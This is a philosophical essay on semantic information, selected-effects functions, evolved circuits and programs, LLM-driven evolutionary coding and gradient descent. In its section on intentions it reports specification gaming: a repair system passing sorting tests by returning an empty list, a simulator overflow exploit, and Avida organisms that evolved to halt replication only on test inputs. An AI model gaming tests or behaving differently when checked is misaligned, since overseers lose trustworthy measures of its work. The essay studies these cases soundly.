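To calculate semantic information, we first measure how much Shannon information the system carries about its environment. We then pair systems with environments at random, change nothing else, and work out how well the systems persist. Any decline in persistence is the value of the information that the shuffling destroyed. The semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that would let the systems persist as well as they did originally. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by the entropy *H* of the system's later states. Lower entropy means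 better persistence, because a living thing stays within a narrow range of states, while a dead one can decay into a vast number of others.

Suppose half the populations face a fox that goes for gaps, and half face one that dodges sideways. In the first group, 90% of strings have 010 in the middle and 10% have 000. In the second group, the proportions are reversed. The bits 010 always beat the fox that goes for gaps, and 000 always beats the one that dodges. After one game, the computer replaces the middle bits of every losing string with random bits.

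Information that the middle bits carry about the fox: 0.53 bits, as in the example of clouds and rain

Entropy of the middle bits after the game, with strings and foxes paired as they evolved: 1.50 bits

Entropy after the game, with strings and foxes paired at random: 2.55 bits

Value of the information: 2.55 − 1.50 = 1.05 bits

Shuffling reduces the share of winners from 90% to 50%. All 0.53 bits are semantic information, because any weaker correlation would make the strings win less often. Suppose the string also has a spare bit, which no rule reads, that records which of two identical computers the population ran on. The string then carries 1.53 bits of Shannon information about its surroundings, but only 0.53 of them are semantic.

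If there is only one fox, the semantic information about it is zero, even if the geese win every game, because a string cannot carry information about something that never varies. This agrees with how Millikan's theory excludes gravity. The measure gives the same result whether the strings evolved, came from coin tosses or were typed in by the engineer, as long as they are matched to the foxes in the same proportions. But like Griffiths's adaptive information, it depends on which other strings and foxes we count alongside a particular string.

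The measure also allows for something like error. If the engineer swaps the two groups of strings, only 10% of them match their foxes. The bits still carry 0.53 bits of Shannon information, but the value is now −0.43 bits, since the strings would do better paired at random. But a negative value indicates harm, which is different from falsehood. Papineau considers the possibility that people benefit from overestimating their social standing because the mistake makes them more enterprising. He can say that such a belief is false but useful, since it has one function in guiding action and another in raising confidence. A measure based only on persistence provides no separate standard by which a helpful belief could be false.

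Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure also makes meaning depend on what is currently at stake. If the engineer stops deleting losing strings, every string persists however the geese play, so the value of the information falls to zero and the bits no longer carry any semantic information. Yet the geese still close the same gaps for the same reasons. On a selected-effects theory, the bits would keep the function they acquired earlier, at least for a while.

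## Experiments on evolved programs and circuits

Maynard Smith claimed that nobody could tell an evolved bit string from a designed one. This claim is partly empirical, and a counterexample to its stronger form had already been published when he made it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip to distinguish two tones.

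### Cells that matter without being wired to the output

The chip was a grid of small cells, and bits in its memory set each cell's logical operation and which of its four neighbours it took signals from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and started with 50 random strings of that length. To score a string, the computer loaded it into the real chip, fed in ten half-second bursts of a square wave, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, and measured how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Each new generation contained an unchanged copy of the best string and 49 offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

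An engineer would normally use a clock or an external timing component for this task, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. In the first generation, the best string produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, after which the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. Thompson used the best string from generation 5,000 as the final circuit.

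To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells as possible at a constant value without harming performance. That left 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the circuit's output. When he fixed the output of one such cell, the circuit worked very badly, although no neighbouring cell took that output as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

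Digital designers exclude such effects. They divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts interact. Thompson's circuit has many feedback loops and no modules, and he wrote that the output waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A judge who decoded the string into a circuit diagram would therefore have good reason to suspect that no engineer drew it, but a judge who saw only the finished circuit's output would not. Thompson did not ask engineers to tell evolved circuits from designed ones, and he conceded that a "genius" designer might do as well with as little silicon. Still, this one circuit makes the stronger form of Maynard Smith's claim implausible, though not the weaker one.

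Maynard Smith's historical criterion clearly still applies, because it concerns why the string has its form, not whether the form looks designed. The algorithm kept copying strings whose circuits separated the tones better, and the final string descends from those. In one respect, this is a better example for him than Fox and Geese, where the engineer's rules supplied every reference to lines and gaps. Nobody assigned a function to the unwired cells in Thompson's circuit, and the chip's designers intended its transistors to act as logic gates, not as parts of the analogue process that Thompson found.

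He did supply the goal, and he had to score the circuits carefully. Earlier experiments that checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold had failed. He also had to adjust the scoring so that a circuit that only connected its input to its output would score zero.

The criterion is harder to apply to single cells. It requires that a cell's effect helped keep the cell in the circuit, but fixing the cell's output shows only whether the circuit needs it now. A cell might have reached its setting by chance and become necessary only once other cells evolved to depend on it. Selection would then have maintained the setting because of its effect. Selection for an effect can't explain the settings of cells that do nothing, even though those settings are part of the same winning string.

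The string's behaviour also depends on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the best string's score dropped by about 7%. Another string in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked throughout the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made small errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. The string codes for the configuration of the cells, much as a gene codes for a sequence of amino acids, but neither the string nor the official diagram of the chip is enough to predict what the circuit will do.

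### Evolving a function that people had also programmed

Thompson had no handwritten circuit to compare with the evolved one. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) wrote their own program for the function they hoped would evolve. They used Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, and began each population with 3,600 copies of a handwritten 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Programs that performed logical functions on pairs of 32-digit binary numbers earned extra running time, which let them make more copies of themselves.

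The most demanding function, EQU, compares two numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits agree. The only logical instruction in Avida is "nand", which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, more than any of the eight simpler functions. The team varied which of these functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
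|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. Lack of trials does not explain the failure, since these populations tested about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million in the first row. The researchers' choice of rewards therefore mattered a great deal, as does an engineer's choice of whether to give points for partial success, but the researchers did not prescribe a route to EQU. It evolved at least once under each of the 36 schemes that left out one or two simpler functions, so it did not depend on any particular function or pair.

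The shortest program for EQU that the team could write had 19 instructions. They disabled the instructions of the first EQU program in each of the 23 successful populations, one at a time, and found that EQU depended on between 17 and 43 instructions, with a median of 28. The count of 17, which is lower than the team's 19, is an underestimate because that program contained redundant parts, so disabling one instruction at a time did not reveal everything it used. In the population they studied most closely, EQU needed 35 instructions, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

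Evolved programs for EQU tended to be longer than the handwritten one and to use the same instructions for several purposes. This is weaker evidence than Thompson's circuit that evolved designs can be told apart from human ones, because the handwritten program performed only one function and could not copy itself. A programmer who had to write a short program that performed several functions and copied itself might also have reused instructions.

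Avida is more informative about history because the team could reconstruct every ancestor. In the same population, EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. The change just before it had destroyed a simple function and more than halved the program's fitness, yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that earlier change. Of the 35 instructions that EQU needed, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of those were in place before any program in the line performed EQU. When EQU first appeared, hardly any of these instructions were there because they contributed to it, but they later persisted for that reason, since selection removed mutants that lost EQU. Instructions can therefore acquire a new selected-effects function without any change in the code.

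### Measuring what an agent keeps in memory

An instruction can have a function without representing anything. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) proposed a way to measure representation directly in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, and tried it on agents that evolved to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

Each agent moves along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. The agent has four upward-facing sensors with a blind spot in the middle, and five of the eight possible sensor readings are ambiguous. To succeed, it has to combine readings from at least two moments, which takes memory.

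A camera's internal state tells us about the scene in front of it, but only because it copies what came through the lens. To exclude such cases, Marstaller and colleagues count only the information that internal states carry about the world beyond what the current sensor readings already carry:

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*) = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

Here *E* is the state of the environment, *M* the agent's internal states and *S* its sensor readings. *H*(*E* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the environment given the readings, and *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*) is the uncertainty given both the readings and the internal states. If the current reading leaves the block equally likely to be moving left or right, and an internal node always records the direction, *R* is 1 bit. If the node is right three times in four, *R* is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If it only repeats the sensors, *R* is zero.

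The researchers evolved neural networks whose wiring could change and networks of logic gates called Markov brains. Each network had ten internal nodes, and evolution ran for 10,000 generations in each of 200 runs. The Markov brains handled all 80 starting situations correctly in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural networks handled 77. Average *R* rose over the generations in both kinds. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher *R* tended to have higher fitness (rank correlation 0.55), but the neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suspect that the neural networks had more difficulty forming memories. Because *R* correlated with fitness in only one of the two architectures, it needs more support before anyone relies on it as a general measure of representation.

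*R* measures correlational information, so it can't distinguish a correct node from a mistaken one. A node that always records the opposite of the block's direction has an *R* of 1 bit, the same as a node that is always right. To call the node mistaken, we need to know which direction it is *supposed* to indicate. We might learn this from its history, if earlier agents caught blocks because a 1 in that node went with movement to the left.

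*R* also includes information that the agent never uses. Marstaller and colleagues test for use separately by forcing a node to 0 or 1 and checking whether performance changes, much as Thompson did with his cells. *R* also depends on how the experimenters describe the world. They reduced 1,600 possible situations to four yes-or-no properties, such as whether the block is large and whether it is moving right, and acknowledged that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. *R* measures how much information a node carries about each property on their list, but it can't establish that the list includes what the node is about.

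One advantage this experiment still has over Fox and Geese is that nobody assigned jobs to the nodes in these networks, whereas an engineer wrote the flag that registers gaps. In one Markov brain that performed perfectly, some nodes carried information about several properties. Eight logical formulas described the whole network, but it was still hard to understand. Marstaller and colleagues also point out that the agents evolve the capacity to form representations but do not inherit the representations themselves. An agent's internal states come to carry information about a block only as the agent watches it fall. If anything here represents the block, it is a state of the running network, not the string that encodes the network.

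### An evolved agent explained without representations

The block-catching task is a variation on one devised by Randall Beer, who came to a very different view of what evolves. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analysed an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. It has seven distance sensors, five neurons between sensors and motors, and two motor neurons. Its score depended on how close it ended up to each circle and how far from each diamond, and it averaged 97% over 10,000 random trials.

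The agent first moves under the falling object and then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans narrow until the agent is underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large movement away. Beer treated the network, the body and the object as a single system and used equations to trace how each influenced the others from moment to moment. He found that small differences in sensory input gradually add up until the agent either approaches the object or avoids it.

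Beer found no detectors for circles or corners in the network. The agent's behaviour depended on the object's width, but no combination of neurons seemed to stand for width. The same neurons were active at several times during trials with either shape, and nothing in them clearly corresponded to a decision. He concluded that the network by itself does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that the distinction emerges only over time, as the network interacts with the agent's body and the falling object.

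He didn't deny that the agent has internal states that reflect its past. Its *R* would almost certainly be above zero. But in his view, a positive *R* isn't enough to show representation. He argued that every physical system has internal states, and that if "representation" means only a correlated internal state, the theory that minds work by manipulating representations loses its empirical content.

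That is a fair criticism of *R*, but it doesn't make Beer's agent a counterexample to teleosemantics. We can use Papineau's recipe to work out what a state represents once we have found a state that a consumer uses to guide its behaviour. If Beer is right, this agent has no such separate state. The agent as a whole still has the selected-effects function of catching circles, so it can fail without misrepresenting anything, as a heart can. Beer describes its misses as a loss of coordination between the agent and the object.

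His conclusion is about one agent, and he had not yet checked whether others that evolved on the same task work similarly. He also admitted that the task requires little memory because the object always stays in view. Marstaller and colleagues designed their version to require memory, so the two results are compatible.

The philosopher Andy Clark raises a more general doubt in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* (2004). He imagines a child who plays the circles and diamonds task as a video game. She sometimes moves the wrong way and knows at once that she has made a mistake. To explain this, we seem to need one state that tracks the shape correctly and a separate process that moves her hand. Beer's agent has no gap between judgment and movement, because its movements are our only evidence of what it "judges". Clark suspects that agents with such a gap will have internal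 states that code for features like roundness. An experimenter could look for this in an evolved agent by checking whether some state still tracks the shape correctly when the agent moves the wrong way.

### Programs with a language model as the source of mutations

In all these experiments the mutations were blind, meaning that a change was no more likely to occur because it would help. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) replace blind mutation with changes proposed by a large language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has the model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with a fitness function that the user typically provides. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's applications include scheduling in data centres and designing hardware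 circuits.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists expert instructions and a starting program among the things the user supplies, in addition to a score. The instructions are in ordinary language, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that they help the model understand what the user intends. The experts in that study spent months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's user can tell the model that produces the mutations what she wants, whereas Maynard Smith's engineer could influence the evolving string only through the rules and the scoring.

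Other groups have since built open-source systems of the same kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which also changes its search strategy as it runs. The runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 rounds of search each. A language model sorted every change to the code into one or more of nine types. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of a human who labelled 200 of the changes without seeing the model's labels.

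The most common type was adjusting numerical settings. This is much like the original Fox and Geese, in which the rules are already there and the search finds the weights. Changes to a program's overall structure were less common but more likely to raise its score. So these systems do sometimes find new structure, though a better score alone doesn't show that they have. (It may also reflect a program that has merely adapted to the scoring.)

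About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a useful bit is usually present because the string inherited it from a successful parent. A line that returns after being deleted may instead be there because the model tends to write such lines, or because its prompt included an older program that contained them. Selection can still explain why the line stays, but it explains less of why the line appeared.

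The amount of information that selection supplies depends on how readily the model produces the improvement. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind successful programs ten times each. Selecting an improvement that the model makes in nine attempts out of ten supplies only −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, while selecting one that it makes once in a hundred attempts supplies about 6.6 bits. The best programs in the mathematical runs were typically only six steps from the starting program. Even if each step selected the best of 100 candidates, six steps would supply no more than about 40 bits, far fewer than it takes to specify a program of any substantial length. Most of the rest comes from the starting program and the model, which learned to program largely from code that people had written.

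AlphaEvolve's programs are in ordinary programming languages, and a judge might well mistake one for a programmer's work. This resemblance would not show that selection can do what a programmer does, since the language model would produce human-looking code even if the system chose among its proposals at random. A single line of such a program can be partly written and partly selected. A variable called "gap" would be connected with gaps mainly because of how people use the word. But if the search settles on a weight of 2 for that variable because programs with other weights scored worse, the weight has the same kind of history as the bits 010 in Fox and Geese.

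## Whether an evolved program contains intentions

Maynard Smith wrote that a handwritten program carries instructions embodying the engineer's intentions. He meant that the engineer, not the program, has the intentions. She wants the geese to close gaps, believes that a certain line of code will make them do so, and writes the line for that reason. An evolved string has no such author, so any intentions it contains must come from the engineer who set up the search, from selection, or from the program itself.

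"Intentionality" in the 2000 paper means being about something, so even if Maynard Smith's argument succeeded, it would not show that an evolved program contains intentions. He notes that people intend their forecasts to change what readers do, but a genome meets his test for intentionality because of its history of selection, whether or not anything intended the result.

### The engineer's intentions

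An engineer who runs a genetic algorithm to find a string that wins at Fox and Geese intends to obtain some winning string. The string 110010001 fulfils that intention, but she had no intentions about how much weight each rule should have. Similarly, a diner who orders the soup of the day and is served leek soup gets what she ordered, though she intended only to eat soup and never specifically leeks.

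Even her general intention may not reach the program, because the algorithm responds only to the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of searches that surprised them. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scores each version by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed. For example, a test that counts neighbouring numbers in the wrong order would count one such pair in the list 3, 1, 2, but none in 1, 2, 3 or in an empty list.

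In another case, from 1997, the researcher Robert Feldt wanted software that would bring aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. Each simulated aircraft hooked onto a cable, and the evolving program controlled the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero because numbers that are too large can roll over. Although Feldt wanted gentle braking, the algorithm was copying programs because they braked too violently for the simulator to measure.

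Rewriting the score doesn't always produce the intended behavior. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air, and scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

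An engineer does not necessarily intend everything her fitness function rewards, even though she wrote it. The people who tested GenProg wrote their tests to get a program that sorts, and they did not want one that returns an empty list. Handwritten programs also fail to do what their authors want, but their bugs usually get in by oversight. The instruction to return an empty list, by contrast, spread because it passed the tests, so on the selected-effects definition its function is to pass them, although nobody intended the program to pass them that way.

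Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often researchers select for something other than what they intended. They think this mismatch is probably the most common surprise in the field.

An evolved program can produce the result an engineer wanted by means the engineer did not intend. In one experiment, digital organisms earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They had no way to sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One organism achieved a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter, which the researchers had not planned, and stopped exactly at the end.

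This makes evolved programs hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as something made intentionally to accomplish a purpose, which excludes by-products such as the shavings from a wood carving. The organism was not a by-product, since the researchers ran the search to get organisms that followed the trail, but they did not intentionally make the counter. The entry describes a similar puzzle about a path that people wear by repeatedly walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden. The puzzle is whether noticing and approving of the path would make it an artefact, or whether somebody would have to maintain it. If the researchers approve of the counter and keep the organism for its sake, their intention helps to explain why the counter is still there, but it cannot explain how the counter arose.

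### Reasons that nobody had

A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This benefits the chick, which will not have to share the food its foster parents bring, but the chick does not know that this is the reason. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why a trait exists, although neither the organism nor anything that shaped it ever represented the reason. According to Rouse's summary in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Dennett developed the idea in 2014 by arguing that once organisms reproduce and sustain their lineages, we can explain some patterns by their place in a larger, purposive process. On this view, organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent those reasons or give them to anyone.

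Researchers who used genetic algorithms to evolve computer programs found that the programs kept growing until running them made the search very slow. Much of the added code did nothing. If mutation changes one random line in every copy, it always hits a working line in a ten-line program where every line matters, but only one time in ten if the program also has ninety idle lines. Most changes to working lines do harm, so the longer program leaves more undamaged offspring. In Dennett's terms, this protection was the rationale for the idle code before any researcher had thought of it. The fitness function did not reward length, so selection can favour something the engineer neither wanted nor scored. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution has its own "agenda", and the quotation marks are theirs.

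Dennett argues that such talk describes something real. A true statement about what someone thinks or wants often becomes false when one description of a thing is replaced with another, because it depends on how the person conceives of that thing. For example, George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but the king was not wondering whether Scott was Scott. Dennett points out that the same is true of statements about selection. In the earlier example, geese that closed gaps also tended to drift left, but the algorithm did not select them *for* drifting left.

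Processes with no purpose behave in the same way, which undermines this argument. To adapt an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, suppose that pebbles fall through a crack in a rock, and that all the small ones happen to be white. The pebbles that fall through are all white, but they fall through because they are small, not because they are white. Whether an explanation is true often depends on which property it mentions, so this dependence is no evidence of purpose.

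Dennett also holds that we fully understand natural selection only from the "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to predict and explain what it does. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) objects that the beliefs attributed to "Mother Nature" play no role, because she simply does what she "desires" to do. He agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would miss real patterns in selection, but thinks a simpler framework can capture them.

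For example, someone who wants to stay dry will leave her umbrella at home if she believes the day will be fine, and if she gets wet, her mistaken belief explains why. A genetic algorithm copies the highest-scoring strings, but it has no beliefs about how to get better ones, so it can't be mistaken about that.

Selection also lacks foresight. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, which many expected to improve the results, the organisms stopped mutating. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that didn't mutate did better in the short run, but their descendants could no longer adapt. An agent that wanted better organisms and could foresee this would have kept some mutation.

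Dennett accepts that natural selection represents nothing, so even on his account it has no intentions in the ordinary sense. A free-floating rationale is roughly what a designer would have had in mind if there had been one. Talking as if there were a designer can still be useful. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to adopt an "adversarial mindset" and look for ways an evolving agent could exploit their choices, which can help even if the agent has no intentions.

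### The program's own intentions

Davidson, the philosopher who later imagined Swampman, argued in the 1960s that people act for a reason when a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will promote it together cause them to act. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs, because it involves commitment. A woman may want both to see a film tonight and to stay at home. Once she intends to see the film, she normally stops weighing the two, works out how to get to the cinema and turns down conflicting invitations. She may reconsider if the film is cancelled, but not every time she thinks of staying at home.

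On this view, an agent with an intention represents a goal, has beliefs about how to achieve it, and is committed in a way that guides its later choices. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, asks what makes reasons the agent's own. She says the agent must be able to make mistakes and must have a kind of holism, which means roughly that its states guide its behaviour together rather than one by one. But she argues that acting for reasons doesn't require fully general concepts, which an agent could use in any context and combine freely in inference. An animal's reasons might be confined to one kind of situation, such as its social life. If so, the fact that a program can think only about Fox and Geese doesn't by itself rule out its having intentions.

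The evolved Fox and Geese program nevertheless fails on every count. It does not represent the goal of trapping the fox, which appears only in the fitness function. The engineer could delete the fitness function after the search, and the geese would play as before. The program's flags register whether a move leaves a gap, but nothing in it connects closing gaps with trapping the fox. If the engineer changed the rules so that the geese won by letting the fox through, they would still block its way. The program also makes no commitments, since it adds up the weights again on every turn and keeps no plan between turns. Even a heavy weight on keeping in line is not a standing commitment, because the program never adopted it and cannot reconsider it.

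More impressive behaviour can also lack intentions. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever one mutated, the system tested the mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. He then varied the inputs at random, as in the organisms' normal environment. Some organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time, so they had a chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

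A person who worked slowly only when an inspector was watching would probably intend to deceive the inspector. To behave similarly, Ofria's organisms needed only a link between certain inputs and a halt in copying. Only mutants with that link survived the test, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the organisms represented a test or an examiner.

The engineer could instead let the algorithm evolve whole programs rather than weights, and one of them might plan ahead. It keeps in memory a position in which the geese have trapped the fox in the left-hand corner. It predicts how the fox would reply to various sequences of moves, chooses a sequence that leads to that position, and stores the sequence as a plan. On later turns it considers only moves that fit the plan, unless the fox does something the program didn't predict.

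The engineer could test this description by interfering with the program's memory. If she changes the stored corner from the left-hand one to the right-hand one, and the geese find a new way to drive the fox there, the stored corner is working as a goal. If she makes the predictions false, and the geese choose a plan that would work if those predictions were true, the predictions are working as beliefs about means. To check for commitment, she can wait until a slightly shorter route opens up halfway through a plan. A program that picks the best move each time would switch to it, whereas a committed one would usually carry on and avoid moves that would spoil its later steps.

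If the program passed all these tests, there would be a good case that it had intentions of a modest kind. Searle would disagree, since he thought symbols in a computer have only derived intentionality, so the program's goal would not really be about the corner and could not be part of an intention to reach it. Davidson would also disagree, because he held that only creatures with language have beliefs. Hurley's position is more favourable to the program, since the geese can make mistakes, and their goal and predictions guide them only in combination.

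None of these tests depends on how the program came about. If a programmer typed in the same code, the geese would plan just as well. Natural selection produced people, who have intentions, and ferns, which presumably don't, so selection neither rules out intentions nor guarantees them. In Fox and Geese, the fitness function scores only how the geese play. Against one predictable fox, a fixed list of moves could win as often as the planner, and the algorithm would then copy both equally often. Planning would have an advantage only if the foxes varied too much for a simple list or set of rules to handle.

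The planner's goal could also differ from the engineer's. Suppose the planner evolved against foxes that were easiest to trap on the left, and it still drives the fox to the left corner when the right one would be easier. The engineer wanted the geese to trap the fox anywhere, and selection doesn't represent goals. So if anything intends to drive the fox to the left, the program does.

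## Whether training a neural network is selection, and for what

On a selected-effects theory, the bits of an evolved string have functions because selection kept them for what they did. But engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights in a calculated direction, rather than evolving them. If gradient descent isn't a kind of selection, trained weights may not have selected-effects functions. If it is, we still need to know what it selects for. A language model's training might favour true statements, or only likely ones.

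### One set of weights and no rejected candidates

Each step of gradient descent replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *η* *E*′(*w*), where *E*′(*w*) is the slope of the error. In the earlier example, with an error of (*w* − 3)² and *η* = 0.1, the first step moved the weight from 0 to 0.6. A mutate-and-keep search would instead add a random amount to the weight and compare the errors before and after. Starting from 0, the computer would keep a mutation of +0.5, which lowers the error from 9 to 6.25, and undo a mutation of −0.5, which raises it to 12.25.

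Gradient descent never tries a value and rejects it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have improved the score. This check is hypothetical, because the computer finds the slope by calculus and does not run the network with the alternative values. It also doesn't check whether the value it moves to lowers the error. With *η* = 1.1, the first step takes the weight from 0 to 6.6, and the error rises to 12.96. A mutate-and-keep search would discard that value, but gradient descent accepts it and calculates the next step from there.

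In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is nevertheless a form of artificial selection. Weight settings that reduce the error tend to survive training, much as traits that raise fitness tend to survive in a population. On their view, a setting's function is its role in reducing the error. They say the crucial difference is that training changes weights in a particular direction, while mutations are random. But they think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, because both processes optimize something and so create a goal, along with normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

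This argument skips a step, because a selected-effects function depends on why a thing is there, not on whether some process has a goal. A better argument is that a trained weight has its value because of that value's effects. Suppose a weight moves to 0.6 and later settles at 3. When it first reaches 0.6, that value has had no effects yet, like a new mutation. Once it has settled at 3, it stays there because any departure would raise the error and the following steps would reverse it. By the same argument, a weight that never affects the network's output has no function, because the slope of the error with respect to that weight is always zero and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value.

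### Selection without reproduction

Biologists normally expect selection to act on a population whose members reproduce. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes a wider category that requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. One of his models is a single combination lock, never copied, with 23 lettered wheels. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to be solved in order from left to right.

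Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection. Large errors generally produce large steps, so poor settings soon change and good ones last. In the one-weight example, a weight at 0 moves by 0.6 in the next step, while a weight at 2.9 moves by 0.02. The random variation comes from the data, since in practice the computer calculates each step from a random sample of the training examples. He concedes that the gradient biases this variation, and compares the process to selective breeding. He says he included neural networks "mostly to stimulate ideas".

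The requirement of randomness seems unnecessary here. The one-weight example involves no sampling, and the weight still ends up at 3 because of its effect on the error. The comparison with breeding is also loose. A breeder chooses which animals become parents, but the mutations in their offspring are as undirected as in the wild. Gradient descent is more like a breeder who could calculate which change to each gene would help, and then make all the changes at once.

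In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau define a trait's function as the effect that helped it to reproduce *or persist* better than others in a population. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron fires at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third that makes the rat eat. If the brain keeps the first connection because it led to food, and eliminates the second, the first has the function of causing the rat to eat, even though it never made a copy of itself.

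The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objected that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau answer that the rocks do not form a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others, whereas connections in the brain compete.

Weights in a network interact in some cases and not in others. Suppose the output is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the desired output is 3. If *w*₁ is already 3 and *w*₂ is 0, the error is zero and *w*₂ stays where it is, so the success of one weight keeps the other from changing. Now suppose a network modelled on the rat has one weight for red things and one for blue, and red and blue things never appear together. Each weight then changes only in response to its own examples, and the two weights affect each other no more than two rocks do. It would be strange to conclude from this that the weight for red things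 has no function, since training still raised it because red things were food.

Garson and Papineau's other reply to the rocks example is that selection in biology is cumulative, whereas the sea sorts the rocks once and nothing builds on the result. This reply suits neural networks better, because gradient descent is also cumulative, with each step starting from where the last one ended.

Garson and Papineau do not treat all learning as selection. They exclude Hebbian learning, in which neurons that fire together become connected whether or not the connection does any good. They hold that such connections get their functions from the evolved mechanism that makes them, just as a chameleon's new shade of brown does. Someone who denied that gradient descent is selection could likewise say that trained weights get their functions from the training algorithm. Engineers wrote that algorithm, so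 the weights' functions would ultimately depend on the engineers' purposes. This argument is unnecessary, though, because gradient descent has feedback on whether a change helps, which Hebbian learning lacks.

### How random mutations add up to a gradient

Random mutation can also produce something close to directed change, because the average of many small mutations, weighted by their scores, approximates a gradient step. Methods called evolution strategies use this by scoring many slightly mutated copies of a network and combining the mutations into a single change to the original.

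To see why this works for one weight, let *ε* be a random mutation with an average of 0 and a variance of *σ*². If the mutation is small, the mutant's error is approximately

*E*(*w* + *ε*) ≈ *E*(*w*) + *ε* *E*′(*w*)

Now multiply both sides by *ε* and average over many mutations. The first term on the right disappears, because *ε* averages 0, and the second becomes the variance times the slope:

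average of *ε* *E*(*w* + *ε*) ≈ *σ*² *E*′(*w*)

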